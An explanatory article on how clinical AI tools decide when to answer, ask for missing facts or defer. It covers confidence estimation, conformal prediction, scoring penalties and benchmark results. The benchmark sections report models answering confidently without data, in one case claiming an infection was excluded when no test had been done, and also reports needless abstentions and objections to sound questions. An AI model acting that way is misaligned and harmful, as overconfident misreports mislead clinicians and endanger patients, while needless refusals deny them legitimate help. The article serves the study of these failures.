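A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as p. For a written answer, a common substitute is the average log-probability of its tokens, but this depends on the wording as well as the content. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" split the probability of the same diagnosis, so each can look uncertain even when their combined probability is high. A wrong answer can also have a very high probability, as it did when Qwen3-8B answered both yes and no about exercise and cholesterol. Some vendors also withhold these probabilities.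 OpenAI does not disclose them for its reasoning models, so one part of *Knowing When to Abstain* could not include those models.

A tool can have its model rate its own confidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of this on recent models. In RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark from Ashoka University in India, a model has to rate its confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and may reply "I don't know". Confident answers gain points if right and lose points if wrong, and "I don't know" scores zero. Over 200 cases, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the highest-scoring of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

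Gemini 3 Pro made the most correct diagnoses, but Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to defer to a radiologist. A hospital that wants a tool to defer well should therefore not choose it by accuracy alone. Several leading commercial models made many misdiagnoses with high confidence. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports the same problem in older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. They scored 98.1% on explaining terms and anatomy, but most of their safety-critical errors came with high stated confidence. A threshold on stated confidence would not have caught most of those errors.

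A tool can also ask its model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as p. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a guess tends to vary from one attempt to the next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A tool that compared the three would have found no agreement and deferred.

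But agreement only shows that an answer is stable. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model always replied 2 or 3, both wrong, so it gave one of those answers at least five times. In a clinic, a model might assume in all ten attempts that the woman with pneumonia has normal kidneys and recommend the usual dose of amoxicillin. The agreement would be 100%, even though nobody has tested her kidneys for three years. Repeating the question with the documents in a different order is a harder test.

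All of these signals need checking against real outcomes. If a hospital finds that answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, it can treat a stated 95% as 80%. This works only when confidence varies with accuracy, because if a model assigns 95% to every answer, adjusting that number cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. One of the two versions in *Knowing When to Abstain* works like this:

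1. Collect a calibration set of cases whose right answers are known and which the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer.
3. Find the cut-off that 90% of these scores do not exceed. (The exact formula goes slightly higher when the calibration set is small.)
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

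Suppose the cut-off is 0.8, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.2. For one breathless man, the model gives probabilities of 0.85 for pneumonia, 0.10 for a clot in the lung and 0.05 for heart failure. The set contains only pneumonia, so the tool can answer. For another man, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, in the same order. The set contains both pneumonia and a clot, so the tool defers, and it can show the clinician which two diagnoses it could not separate.

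The coverage guarantee is that the set contains the right answer for at least 90% of new patients. It holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because a poor model produces larger sets. That makes it more dependable than any threshold on raw confidence, but the new patients must resemble the calibration patients so closely that a statistician could not separate the two groups if they were mixed together.

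The condition is easy to meet in a benchmark. *Knowing When to Abstain* randomly assigned 30% of each dataset to calibration and tested the models on the other 70%. A random split makes the two groups similar, but a hospital may calibrate a tool on ward patients with full blood results and then install it in a clinic where half the results are missing. The 90% then no longer applies, and nothing in the tool's output will look different.

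The guarantee is also an average over all patients, including those for whom the tool defers. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients have sets with a single answer, and 80 of those answers are wrong. The other 500 have larger sets, 20 of which lack the right answer. Coverage is 90%, the guaranteed level. But the tool gives a definite answer only for the first 500 patients, so its selective error is 16%.

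*Act or Defer* addresses this problem with StratCP, a method that first selects the patients for whom the tool is confident enough to act. It keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among those patients, within a limit the clinician chooses. The tool defers on the remaining patients. This guarantee is much more useful to a hospital because it covers the answers that somebody will act on. It still requires new patients to resemble the calibration patients.

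### How scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Ordinary exam scoring gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Abstaining is therefore penalized as much as an error, so the threshold under Chow's rule is 1 − 1/1 = 0, and guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess might be right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

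One way to set the threshold is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

The table compares two hypothetical tools on a test of 100 questions. Both answer 70 correctly. On the other 30, one tool guesses and gets 12 right and 18 wrong, while the other abstains.

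| Confidence target (t) | Points lost per error | Tool that guesses | Tool that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 82 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 64 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 28 | 70 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −260 | 70 |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

This marking scheme is a form of Chow's rule. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + t/(1 − t), or 1/(1 − t), points. With these losses as the deferral cost D and the error cost E, Chow's confidence threshold, 1 − D/E, equals t. A developer who has already estimated the clinical costs can therefore set the penalty for a wrong answer at (E − D)/D. If an error costs 20 and a deferral costs 1, a wrong answer should lose 19 points. If the deferral costs 5 instead, a wrong answer should lose 3.

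Kalai and colleagues think it impractical to match penalties to real-world harm, because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. This objection is fair for a general benchmark but weaker for a hospital that tests one tool on one task. Their case for stating the confidence target openly is stronger. If the test designer keeps the penalty secret, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and a model that does well under one penalty may do badly under another.

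The paper proposes such targets but does not report whether models follow them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that developers test this by running the same cases with several targets and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. As the target rises, a tool that works as intended will answer less often, and a larger share of its answers will be right. If it answers the same cases whether the target is 0.50 or 0.95, the instruction has had no effect.

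RadLE 2.0 already deducts points for errors, and The Decoder reports that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more. Open-weight models (whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run) and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case. However, a fully confident wrong answer loses only as much as a fully confident right answer gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever p is above 0.50, far below the 0.95 in the amoxicillin example. A model could be well tuned to RadLE 2.0 and still answer far too often in a clinic where an error is 20 times as harmful as a deferral.

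### When a confident tool lacks the data

Confidence that an answer is right is different from knowing that the record contains enough information to give one. In theory, the difference should not matter, because a perfect estimate of p would already account for gaps in the record. For example, a missing kidney result would lower p for the usual dose of amoxicillin, and the tool would defer if p fell below the ordinary threshold.

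A tool can be well calibrated on average and badly overconfident on incomplete records. Suppose it reports 95% confidence for each of 1,000 patients. It is right for 882 of the 900 with complete records (98%) and for 68 of the 100 with incomplete ones (68%). It is therefore right for 950 of the 1,000, which makes it perfectly calibrated overall. With a threshold of 0.95, it answers every case, including the 100 for which answering does 6.4 times as much harm on average as deferring. A developer would find this only by checking calibration separately on incomplete records.

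In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a model's confidence shows that a question has no answer. Wagner gave five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, along with 1,000 questions from CREPE that people had posted on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption.

He measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random item from one group above a random item from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range over the five models. The second row is the model's own estimate of whether it can answer the question, and the third is a simple program whose only input is which words the question contains.

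| Signal | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false assumption (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from token probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Model's own estimate | – | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words of the question alone | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Model's internal state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

Confidence predicted fairly well whether an answer was right, but poorly whether the question had an answer. It was nearly useless on CREPE, where the models answered questions with false assumptions as fluently as sound ones. A second program, which Wagner trained on the numbers inside the model, did much better. Its near-perfect results on SelfAware are misleading because the unanswerable questions there use different vocabulary from the answerable ones, and even a program given only the words reached 0.87. The CREPE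 results of about 0.7 are a more realistic guide.

Telling the models to look for false assumptions did not fix the problem. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the false assumptions but also to 57% of the sound questions. In one reply, it denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the false assumptions and 78% of the sound questions, so it could not tell them apart. An instruction to be careful can therefore make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing when to abstain.

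Wagner then gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the internal signal marked as most suspect. Llama objected to 42% of the false assumptions and 14% of the sound questions. He says this roughly tripled the precision of its objections, but with equal numbers of both kinds of question, these rates imply a rise from 56% to 75%. This is still a real gain over choosing 35% of the questions at random, which led Llama to object to 26% of the false assumptions and 20% of the sound questions.

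He therefore proposes two thresholds. The tool answers only if one score shows that the question is answerable and another shows that the answer is probably right. In a test on SelfAware, he required the tool to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to give at most half the wrong answers it otherwise would have. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two thresholds let through 12 of 16 correct answers, compared with 5 of 16 for a single confidence threshold. A single score that combined both signals let through 13, but it cannot show which of the two risks a given threshold controls.

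These numbers are very small, and a tool that may give half of its wrong answers is far from safe enough for prescribing. The models also answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, and larger models may be better at estimating whether their answers are correct. None of the questions concerned a patient with missing data. Still, the pattern is consistent with ClinDet-Bench, where most errors came from assuming values.

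The two signals may not be fully separate. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the three reasons for abstaining given in *Know Your Limits*, which are the query, gaps in the model's knowledge, and human values. In two small models, the researchers found an internal pattern that controls each kind of abstention, and the patterns partly overlapped. Developers can read these patterns only if they have access to the model's internals, which commercial vendors generally do not provide.

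A tool can also be trained to recognize cases with too little clinical data for a definite diagnosis, as Zhou and colleagues did with the language model ConfiDx. Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026), who discuss ConfiDx in *The value of doubt*, think this makes it more useful to physicians, who can then better recognize and explain the uncertainty.

A developer who can do neither can still add a separate check before the confidence threshold. For an amoxicillin prescription, the check might look for a documented allergy history and a recent kidney function result. If either is missing, 97% confidence should not be enough for the tool to answer. The tool need not defer immediately, since asking the patient what happened when they last took penicillin may be much less burdensome than a deferral.

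## Searching the record and asking for missing facts before deferring

A fact missing from a tool's input text may still be in the patient's record, or the patient may know it. The tool can search the record or ask before it defers, but both take time, so it needs a rule for when to stop.

### When a missing fact is worth getting

A tool should seek a fact only if some possible value would change its decision and the expected gain exceeds the cost of getting the fact. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. To calculate it, let L be the average loss from the best option available now, whether that is answering or deferring. For each possible result v of the search or question, let P(v) be its probability and L(v) the average loss from the best option once the tool has that result. The gain is:

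G = L − the sum of P(v) × L(v) over all possible results

If k is the cost of getting the fact, the tool should seek it when G > k.

In the earlier example, a wrong answer about amoxicillin has a harm score of 20 and a deferral has a score of 1. A tool with 90% confidence should defer, so L is 1. Before deferring, it could ask the woman with pneumonia about her last dose of penicillin. In this example, there is an 80% chance that her reply settles the question and a 20% chance that she can't remember, in which case the tool defers. The average loss after asking is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the gain is 0.8. If asking takes a minute and that delay has a harm score of 0.1, the tool should ask. If she is newly confused and has only a 5% chance of giving a usable reply, the gain is 0.05, which is less than 0.1, so the tool should defer at once.

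When the available data already settle a question, as they do for the severity of the woman's pneumonia, more information would not change the answer, so even a quick search is not justified.

A tool that considers missing facts one at a time can stop searching too early. Suppose a patient has one CURB-65 point, and her urea and blood pressure are both missing. The tool's best estimate is that her pneumonia isn't severe. One abnormal result would bring her to two points, still below the threshold of three, so neither result may seem worth getting alone. Two abnormal results would change the classification, so the tool has to consider them together.

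The probabilities in this calculation will usually be rough, but the time and burden of each step are easier to rank. Searching a record takes seconds, asking a patient takes minutes, and a blood test requires a needle stick and may take hours. A tool should therefore usually search the record before asking the patient.

### Three meanings of an empty search

A search that returns nothing can mean several things, and the tool should respond differently to each. The examples in the table are invented.

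| Result | Example | What the tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as absent | A nurse reviewed the allergy list last week and entered "no known allergies" | Treat the patient as having no known allergy as of last week |
| Not recorded | The tool read the allergy list and every note, and none of them mentions allergies | Ask the patient |
| Not found | The tool searched the notes for "penicillin", but the only relevant note mentions a rash after Augmentin, a brand that contains amoxicillin | Search again with other terms |

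The absence of a record is sometimes good evidence that something did not happen. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of whether a patient had a CT or MRI scan during a stay in intensive care. If the log of orders for that stay is complete and contains no scan, the right answer is "no". If the record contains a cancelled scan order but no report, the data are insufficient. An order alone doesn't justify a "yes", because the scan may never have taken place.

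This reasoning works for scans because the hospital orders and logs them, but it works badly for allergies, which a patient may have had for decades before anyone at the hospital asked.

A search for a penicillin allergy can also mislead, because the matching note may describe an allergy in the patient's mother or record that a doctor ruled the allergy out. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tested a search system that labels each fact with its time and with whether the note affirms or denies it. The system's accuracy on 362 questions was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of a standard search by similarity of meaning. Physicians also found 56% of the automatically generated reference answers defective, which suggests that building such a test without clinicians is risky.

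### Questions that a database cannot answer

A search cannot find facts that the database was not designed to store. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024) describe a competition on this problem in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*. Teams built systems that either translate a question into SQL, a database query language, or abstain. The questions came from a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean hospital, and the database held the records of 100 American patients.

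The test had 934 answerable and 233 unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones asked for a column that does not exist, and others needed outside knowledge or asked why a clinician had made a decision.

A system earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question. It got 0 for abstaining on an answerable question and lost c points for a wrong answer, including any answer to an unanswerable question. The final score was the average over all questions, expressed as a percentage. The organizers reported results for several values of c and ranked the teams with c = 10. With that penalty, answering a question known to be answerable raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

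The table applies the score to three invented tools on a test of ten questions, eight of them answerable.

| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct abstentions | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% | −230% |
| Answers only when sure | 5 | 0 | 2 | 70% | 70% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20% | 20% |

The next table shows some of the competition's results. The last two columns are not in the paper but can be calculated from the scores, since the drop in score from c = 0 to c = 10 is ten times the error rate.

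| Team | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 10 | Wrong answers | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2% | 81.3% | 8 | 130 |
| PromptMind | 82.6% | 74.9% | 9 | 194 |
| KU-DMIS | 72.1% | 59.2% | 15 | 311 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.2% | 36.1% | 20 | 526 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1% | −713.4% | 849 | 153 |
| Always abstain | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 | 934 |

The winning system made eight mistakes in 1,167 questions and would have outscored a program that always abstains even with a penalty of 99 points per mistake. Lee and colleagues also set the penalty, c, to the number of questions in the test, so that one mistake outweighs all the correct answers, and every team then scored below zero. They rightly conclude that the systems are far from completely reliable, but this penalty depends on the length of the test rather than on harm to patients.

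The winners' methods may also be hard to transfer to a hospital. ProbGate, in third place, set its abstention threshold using the share of unanswerable questions in the validation data, which was 20% there and in the test data. A hospital doesn't know that share in advance. Lee and colleagues caution that adapting a model to the test questions, which seemed to work well here, may not be possible in live use. The models date from 2024, so the scoring method is now more interesting than the scores.

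EHRSQL also doesn't test how a tool reports the most dangerous kind of empty result, a missing entry in a table that exists. If a patient has no entry in the allergy table, a correct query returns nothing, and the scoring rule accepts that as correct. The tool gets the same score whether it then tells the doctor "no allergies" or "no allergies recorded."

### Searching real hospital records

CliniCARE-Bench tests something closer to what a doctor would want from a tool that searches the record. Chatrath and colleagues gave AI agents (language models that use software tools over many steps) access to real, de-identified records from one American hospital. An agent could look up one patient's notes, test results, drugs and orders, run calculations and read guidelines. Clinicians helped write 25 scenarios, each applied to 30 patients, for 750 cases in total.

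For every case, the agent had to answer "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous". In one scenario, it had to decide whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours after a CT scan, based on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. If there is a baseline value, one high enough creatinine result justifies "yes", whatever the other results. A "no" requires at least two results, because a single normal one could miss the peak. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the case is ambiguous, since the usual thresholds don't apply.

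The table shows the results for all 16 systems. "No shortcut" means the verdict was correct and the agent did nothing the clinicians had prohibited, such as treating an order as proof that a procedure took place. "Wrongly definite" is the share of cases requiring abstention in which the system answered "yes" or "no". "Needless abstention" is the share of the remaining cases in which it abstained.

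| Model | Correct | Correct, no shortcut | Wrongly definite | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.9% | 59.1% | 38.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
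| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9% | 60.0% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 65.6% | 36.7% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.7% | 58.3% | 52.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.7% | 58.7% | 40.7% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 60.8% | 39.3% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5% | 54.1% | 52.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.4% | 56.1% | 52.7% | 12.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

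All 16 systems were wrongly definite at a higher rate than they abstained needlessly, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that they abstain too little. The rates support this conclusion, but needless abstentions can still outnumber wrongly definite answers because fewer cases required abstention. The rates imply that 150 cases required it and 600 did not, so Claude Opus 5 was wrongly definite 48 times and abstained needlessly 63 times. Of GPT-5.6 Luna's 190 abstentions, 99 were on cases that the record settled. Like the models that Wagner tested, these systems seem to have trouble choosing when to abstain.

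Gemini 3.1 Pro had by far the lowest rate of wrongly definite answers, but it also searched the least, consulting 69% of the record sources that a case required, while the other systems consulted 81% to 90%. Some of its "lack of data" verdicts may have been correct only by luck, because it had not checked the relevant sources. Kimi K2.7 Code searched the most thoroughly but was wrongly definite in more than half of the cases that required abstention.

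Claude Opus 4.8 generated about 70% more text at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, but its accuracy on a subset of 148 cases rose only from 71.6% to 72.3%. Running a case more than once didn't reliably expose errors either. Five systems each ran the subset three times and gave the same wrong verdict every time on 13.5% to 20.9% of the cases, depending on the system.

### Who decided which cases required abstention?

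Other language models assigned most of the labels. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each given the full criteria and classified every case. They agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183, where the majority verdict became the label. Clinicians labeled only the 11 cases on which all three models disagreed.

Clinicians then checked a sample of 75 cases. Among the 70 with a majority label, they agreed with the label in 64 (91%), including all 46 unanimous cases but only 18 of the 24 split ones. If a quarter of all the split labels in the benchmark are wrong, about 46 cases (6%) are mislabeled. A difference of a few points between two systems is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

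The clinicians also worked from the three models' reports without searching the records themselves, so they would probably have missed any note that all three models missed. However, two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on only 80% of them, so labels from a single doctor would not have been clearly better.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped set the labels and were also among the systems tested. One had the highest accuracy and the other gave the fewest wrongly definite answers. Chatrath and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5's vote made no difference on the unanimous cases. It could still have decided some of the 183 split cases, so both results are somewhat suspect.

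### A test that nobody did

One case shows how an agent can treat missing evidence as a negative finding. A patient with cirrhosis came to hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, confusion that occurs when a failing liver lets toxins build up. The task is to determine whether the record contains a trigger for the confusion and whether doctors checked the likely candidates. The patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and infection of that fluid is the most dangerous possible trigger. Doctors can rule it out only by sampling the fluid with a needle, which nobody had done.

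The reference verdict is "lack of data", but 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence of 78% to 100%. Seven responses included the claim that infection of the fluid had been excluded. Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), in a web article also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*, report that those systems relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "no" even though its response noted that doctors had not checked a key candidate.

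The wrong verdicts are more understandable than they look. The systems found a real trigger, since the patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, and a doctor who considered only the first half of the question might also have said "yes". The claim that infection had been excluded is much harder to defend, and a clinician who believed it might not look for the infection.

If the patient were still in hospital, the stopping rule would apply directly. A positive sample would mean starting antibiotics at once, so the result could change the treatment and would easily justify a needle stick. The right response would be to advise taking the sample now. The patients in CliniCARE-Bench were discharged years ago, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent would advise taking a new sample or ask the patient questions.

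### Why models rarely ask

Language models rarely ask for missing information unless a developer makes them. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as who played Annie, a character in several films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models typically answered it more than 95% of the time. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

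The word "Knowing" in the title slightly overstates the result. Most models were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones, and a model that calls nearly everything ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous questions without understanding them. The instruction to answer the question may also have made the models less likely to ask one of their own. Still, the gap between 60% and 5% is too large for these objections to explain fully.

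Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less. This could be a problem for clinical tools, which often load pages from the patient's record along with the question. A long record may make a case look complete when an essential fact is missing. Su and Cardie did not test clinical questions, though, and the models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old.

### Tools built to ask

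MediQ, a 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues, established a format for testing whether models ask for missing facts in medical cases. The model starts with part of a patient's story and, when uncertain, can ask follow-up questions instead of answering. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this format to 3,061 cases without answer options. GPT-4 acted as the doctor and at first saw only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In each round, it either asked a question or gave a diagnosis. A simulated patient with access to the full case answered truthfully.

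KnowGuard, the researchers' own method, adds medical knowledge to the decision to continue. The researchers turned more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines into a network of over 100,000 links, for example between a drug and its side effects. After every reply, the program works like this:

1. It retrieves links related to the reply and to the evidence it already holds.
2. It ranks them by relevance, by how well they connect with earlier evidence and by whether they concern patients of this kind. Older evidence gradually loses weight.
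3. It gives the top links to GPT-4, which decides whether to ask again or diagnose.

In one case of abdominal pain, the network linked a class of HIV drugs to acute pancreatitis, which led to the diagnosis.

The table compares KnowGuard with other ways of deciding when to stop, using results averaged over three sets of cases. In the last two columns, GPT-4 also had to explain each decision, and the program combined several attempts.

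| How the model decides | Accuracy | Rounds | Accuracy, enhanced | Rounds, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate decision step | 54.5% | 8.5 | – | – |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 | 58.4% | 2.2 | 61.4% | 4.1 |
| Reads long guideline documents | 58.4% | 2.8 | 58.3% | 2.6 |
| Yes-or-no decision | 64.2% | 8.2 | 69.2% | 13.0 |
| Worded confidence scale from MediQ | 64.2% | 5.0 | 64.4% | 5.7 |
| KnowGuard | 68.7% | 5.2 | 73.1% | 5.7 |

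(The MediQ row is a run by Dang and colleagues, not a result that Li and colleagues reported.)

The paper's headline claim is that KnowGuard gained 3.93 percentage points with 7.27 fewer rounds. These figures match the comparison with the enhanced yes-or-no decision, the rival with the highest accuracy but also the longest conversations. KnowGuard gained 8.7 points over the enhanced MediQ scale in about the same number of rounds, which is arguably more impressive.

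Dang and colleagues call each further question an abstention, but KnowGuard never refers a case to a person. It always ends with a diagnosis, and about a quarter of those diagnoses are wrong, so asking good questions doesn't remove the need to defer. KnowGuard also doesn't calculate whether a reply could change the diagnosis or how much burden another question would add. GPT-4 decides when to stop, so the method still depends partly on the self-assessment that the researchers criticize. A newer model might need less help with that decision, or it might only be more confident.

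### Endless questions and leading questions

A tool can ask too many questions. Without a separate decision step, GPT-4 averaged 8.5 rounds of questions and had the lowest accuracy in the table, so many of its questions were presumably useless. The enhanced yes-or-no decision took 13 rounds. A healthy volunteer might tolerate that many, but a feverish 71-year-old would probably give up and leave the case unfinished.

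In principle, the stopping rule limits the number of questions, since the tool should ask another only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. But a model that overestimates the value of its questions will keep asking. A developer can add a hard limit, say five questions, after which the tool defers if the case is still unresolved. Signs of danger should override this process. If the woman with pneumonia is breathing 32 times a minute, the tool should escalate first and ask about penicillin while someone arranges her admission.

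The wording of a question can bias the answer. "You're not allergic to anything, are you?" invites a "no", especially from a patient who is tired or wants to be agreeable. "What happened the last time you took penicillin?" doesn't hint at an expected answer. A test whose simulated patient always tells the truth, like the one Dang and colleagues built, can't detect the effect of a leading question.

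Real patients also forget, and a tool can mistake an uncertain answer for a negative finding, just as it can mistake a failed search for one. If the woman says "I don't think so" and the tool writes "no known allergies" in her notes, every later search will find the allergy recorded as absent. The tool should write that she does not remember a reaction, so that the next clinician knows to ask her daughter.

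## What a deferral rate shows and what it hides

Even a tool that searches well and asks good questions has to defer some cases. The simplest measure of this is the deferral rate, the share of cases deferred. A hospital can calculate it from the software's log without reviewing any cases. But the rate depends on the patients' records as well as on the tool, and two tools with the same rate can differ greatly in safety.

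### Two tools that defer one case in five

Call an undeterminable case open and a determinable one settled. Let s be the share of cases that are open, r the share of open cases that the tool defers, and u the share of settled cases that it defers. Then:

deferral rate = s × r + (1 − s) × u

Suppose two tools each read the same 1,000 records, of which 150 are open and 850 are settled.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
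|---|---|---|
| Open cases deferred (of 150) | 140 (93.3%) | 30 (20%) |
| Settled cases deferred (of 850) | 60 (7.1%) | 170 (20%) |
| All cases deferred (of 1,000) | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |

Tool B's figures are what a hospital would expect from deferring 20% of its patients at random. It gives a premature judgment in 120 cases, compared with 10 for tool A.

Suppose the hospital takes over a clinic whose test results don't transfer, and the share of open cases rises to 40%. Tool A's deferral rate becomes about 42% (0.40 × 0.933 + 0.60 × 0.071), although nobody has changed the tool. Tool B still defers 20% of cases.

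A manager might mistake the rise in tool A's deferral rate for a fault and lower its confidence threshold until the rate returns to 20%. If all of that reduction came from open cases, tool A would defer only 39% of them instead of 93%, making it far more dangerous even though the log would look normal again.

A deferral rate measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to the rate in a clinic, because researchers choose what share of the benchmark's cases call for deferral. By design, about a third of the cases in ClinDet-Bench were undeterminable and a fifth of those in CliniCARE-Bench required abstention.

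A hospital that knows its share of open cases can still use the deferral rate to calculate a minimum number of mistaken decisions. If 400 of 1,000 cases are open and the tool defers 200, it must have answered at least 200 open cases. If only 150 are open and it defers 200, at least 50 deferrals were unnecessary. The real number can be much higher than the minimum, as tool B's 170 unnecessary deferrals show.

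### Precision, recall and selective error

Recall and precision apply to deferral as they do to abstention on test questions. Recall is r in the formula. Precision is the share of deferrals that concern open cases. It is 140/200, or 70%, for tool A and 30/200, or 15%, for tool B. Tool B's precision equals the share of the hospital's cases that are open.

Precision also changes with the mix of records. When 40% of cases are open, tool A's precision rises to 90% and tool B's to 40%, though neither has become better at choosing which cases to defer. Recall and the deferral rate on settled cases stay the same as long as the new open cases are about as easy to recognize as the old ones, so those are the best two figures to ask a vendor for.

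Doctors can estimate precision by reviewing only deferred cases, but to estimate recall they also have to look for open cases among those the tool answered. If they check 100 answers from each tool, they can expect to find about one open case for tool A and 15 for tool B. That is enough to show that the tools differ, but one case is too few to estimate tool A's recall precisely.

Each tool answers 800 of 1,000 cases, so both have a coverage of 80%. Their selective error is the error rate among those answers. Suppose each tool is wrong on 10% of the settled cases it answers and 50% of the open ones, where it is guessing.

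| | Tool A: settled | Tool A: open | Tool B: settled | Tool B: open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 711 | 5 | 612 | 60 |
| Answered wrongly | 79 | 5 | 68 | 60 |
| Deferred | 60 | 140 | 170 | 30 |

Tool A's selective error is 84/800, or 10.5%, and Tool B's is 128/800, or 16%. If either tool had answered all 1,000 cases, 160 answers would have been wrong, or 16%. Tool B's 200 deferrals made extra work for clinicians without making its remaining answers more reliable.

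*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective error as the risk of a "silent" failure, a wrong prediction that the system did not defer. This is the number that matters for a patient who has received an answer, but it excludes patients whose cases the tool deferred. A tool that answers only the ten easiest cases in 1,000 could have a selective error of zero.

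Deferring can also be appropriate when the data are sufficient to settle the case, because the tool may still be bad at interpreting them. If a tool would have misread a scan that any radiologist can read, it was right to defer.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage and selective error both depend on the confidence threshold, so one pair of figures describes only one setting of a tool. Researchers therefore often draw a risk-coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010. In the method described in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), the researcher moves the threshold from 0 to 1, records at each step how many cases the tool still answers and what share of those answers are wrong, and plots the two against each other.

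The table gives four points on such a curve for each tool, with the same error rates as before. The 80% coverage row is the setting described above.

| Coverage | Open cases tool A answers | Settled cases tool A answers | Tool A's selective error | Tool B's selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 850 | 16.0% | 16.0% |
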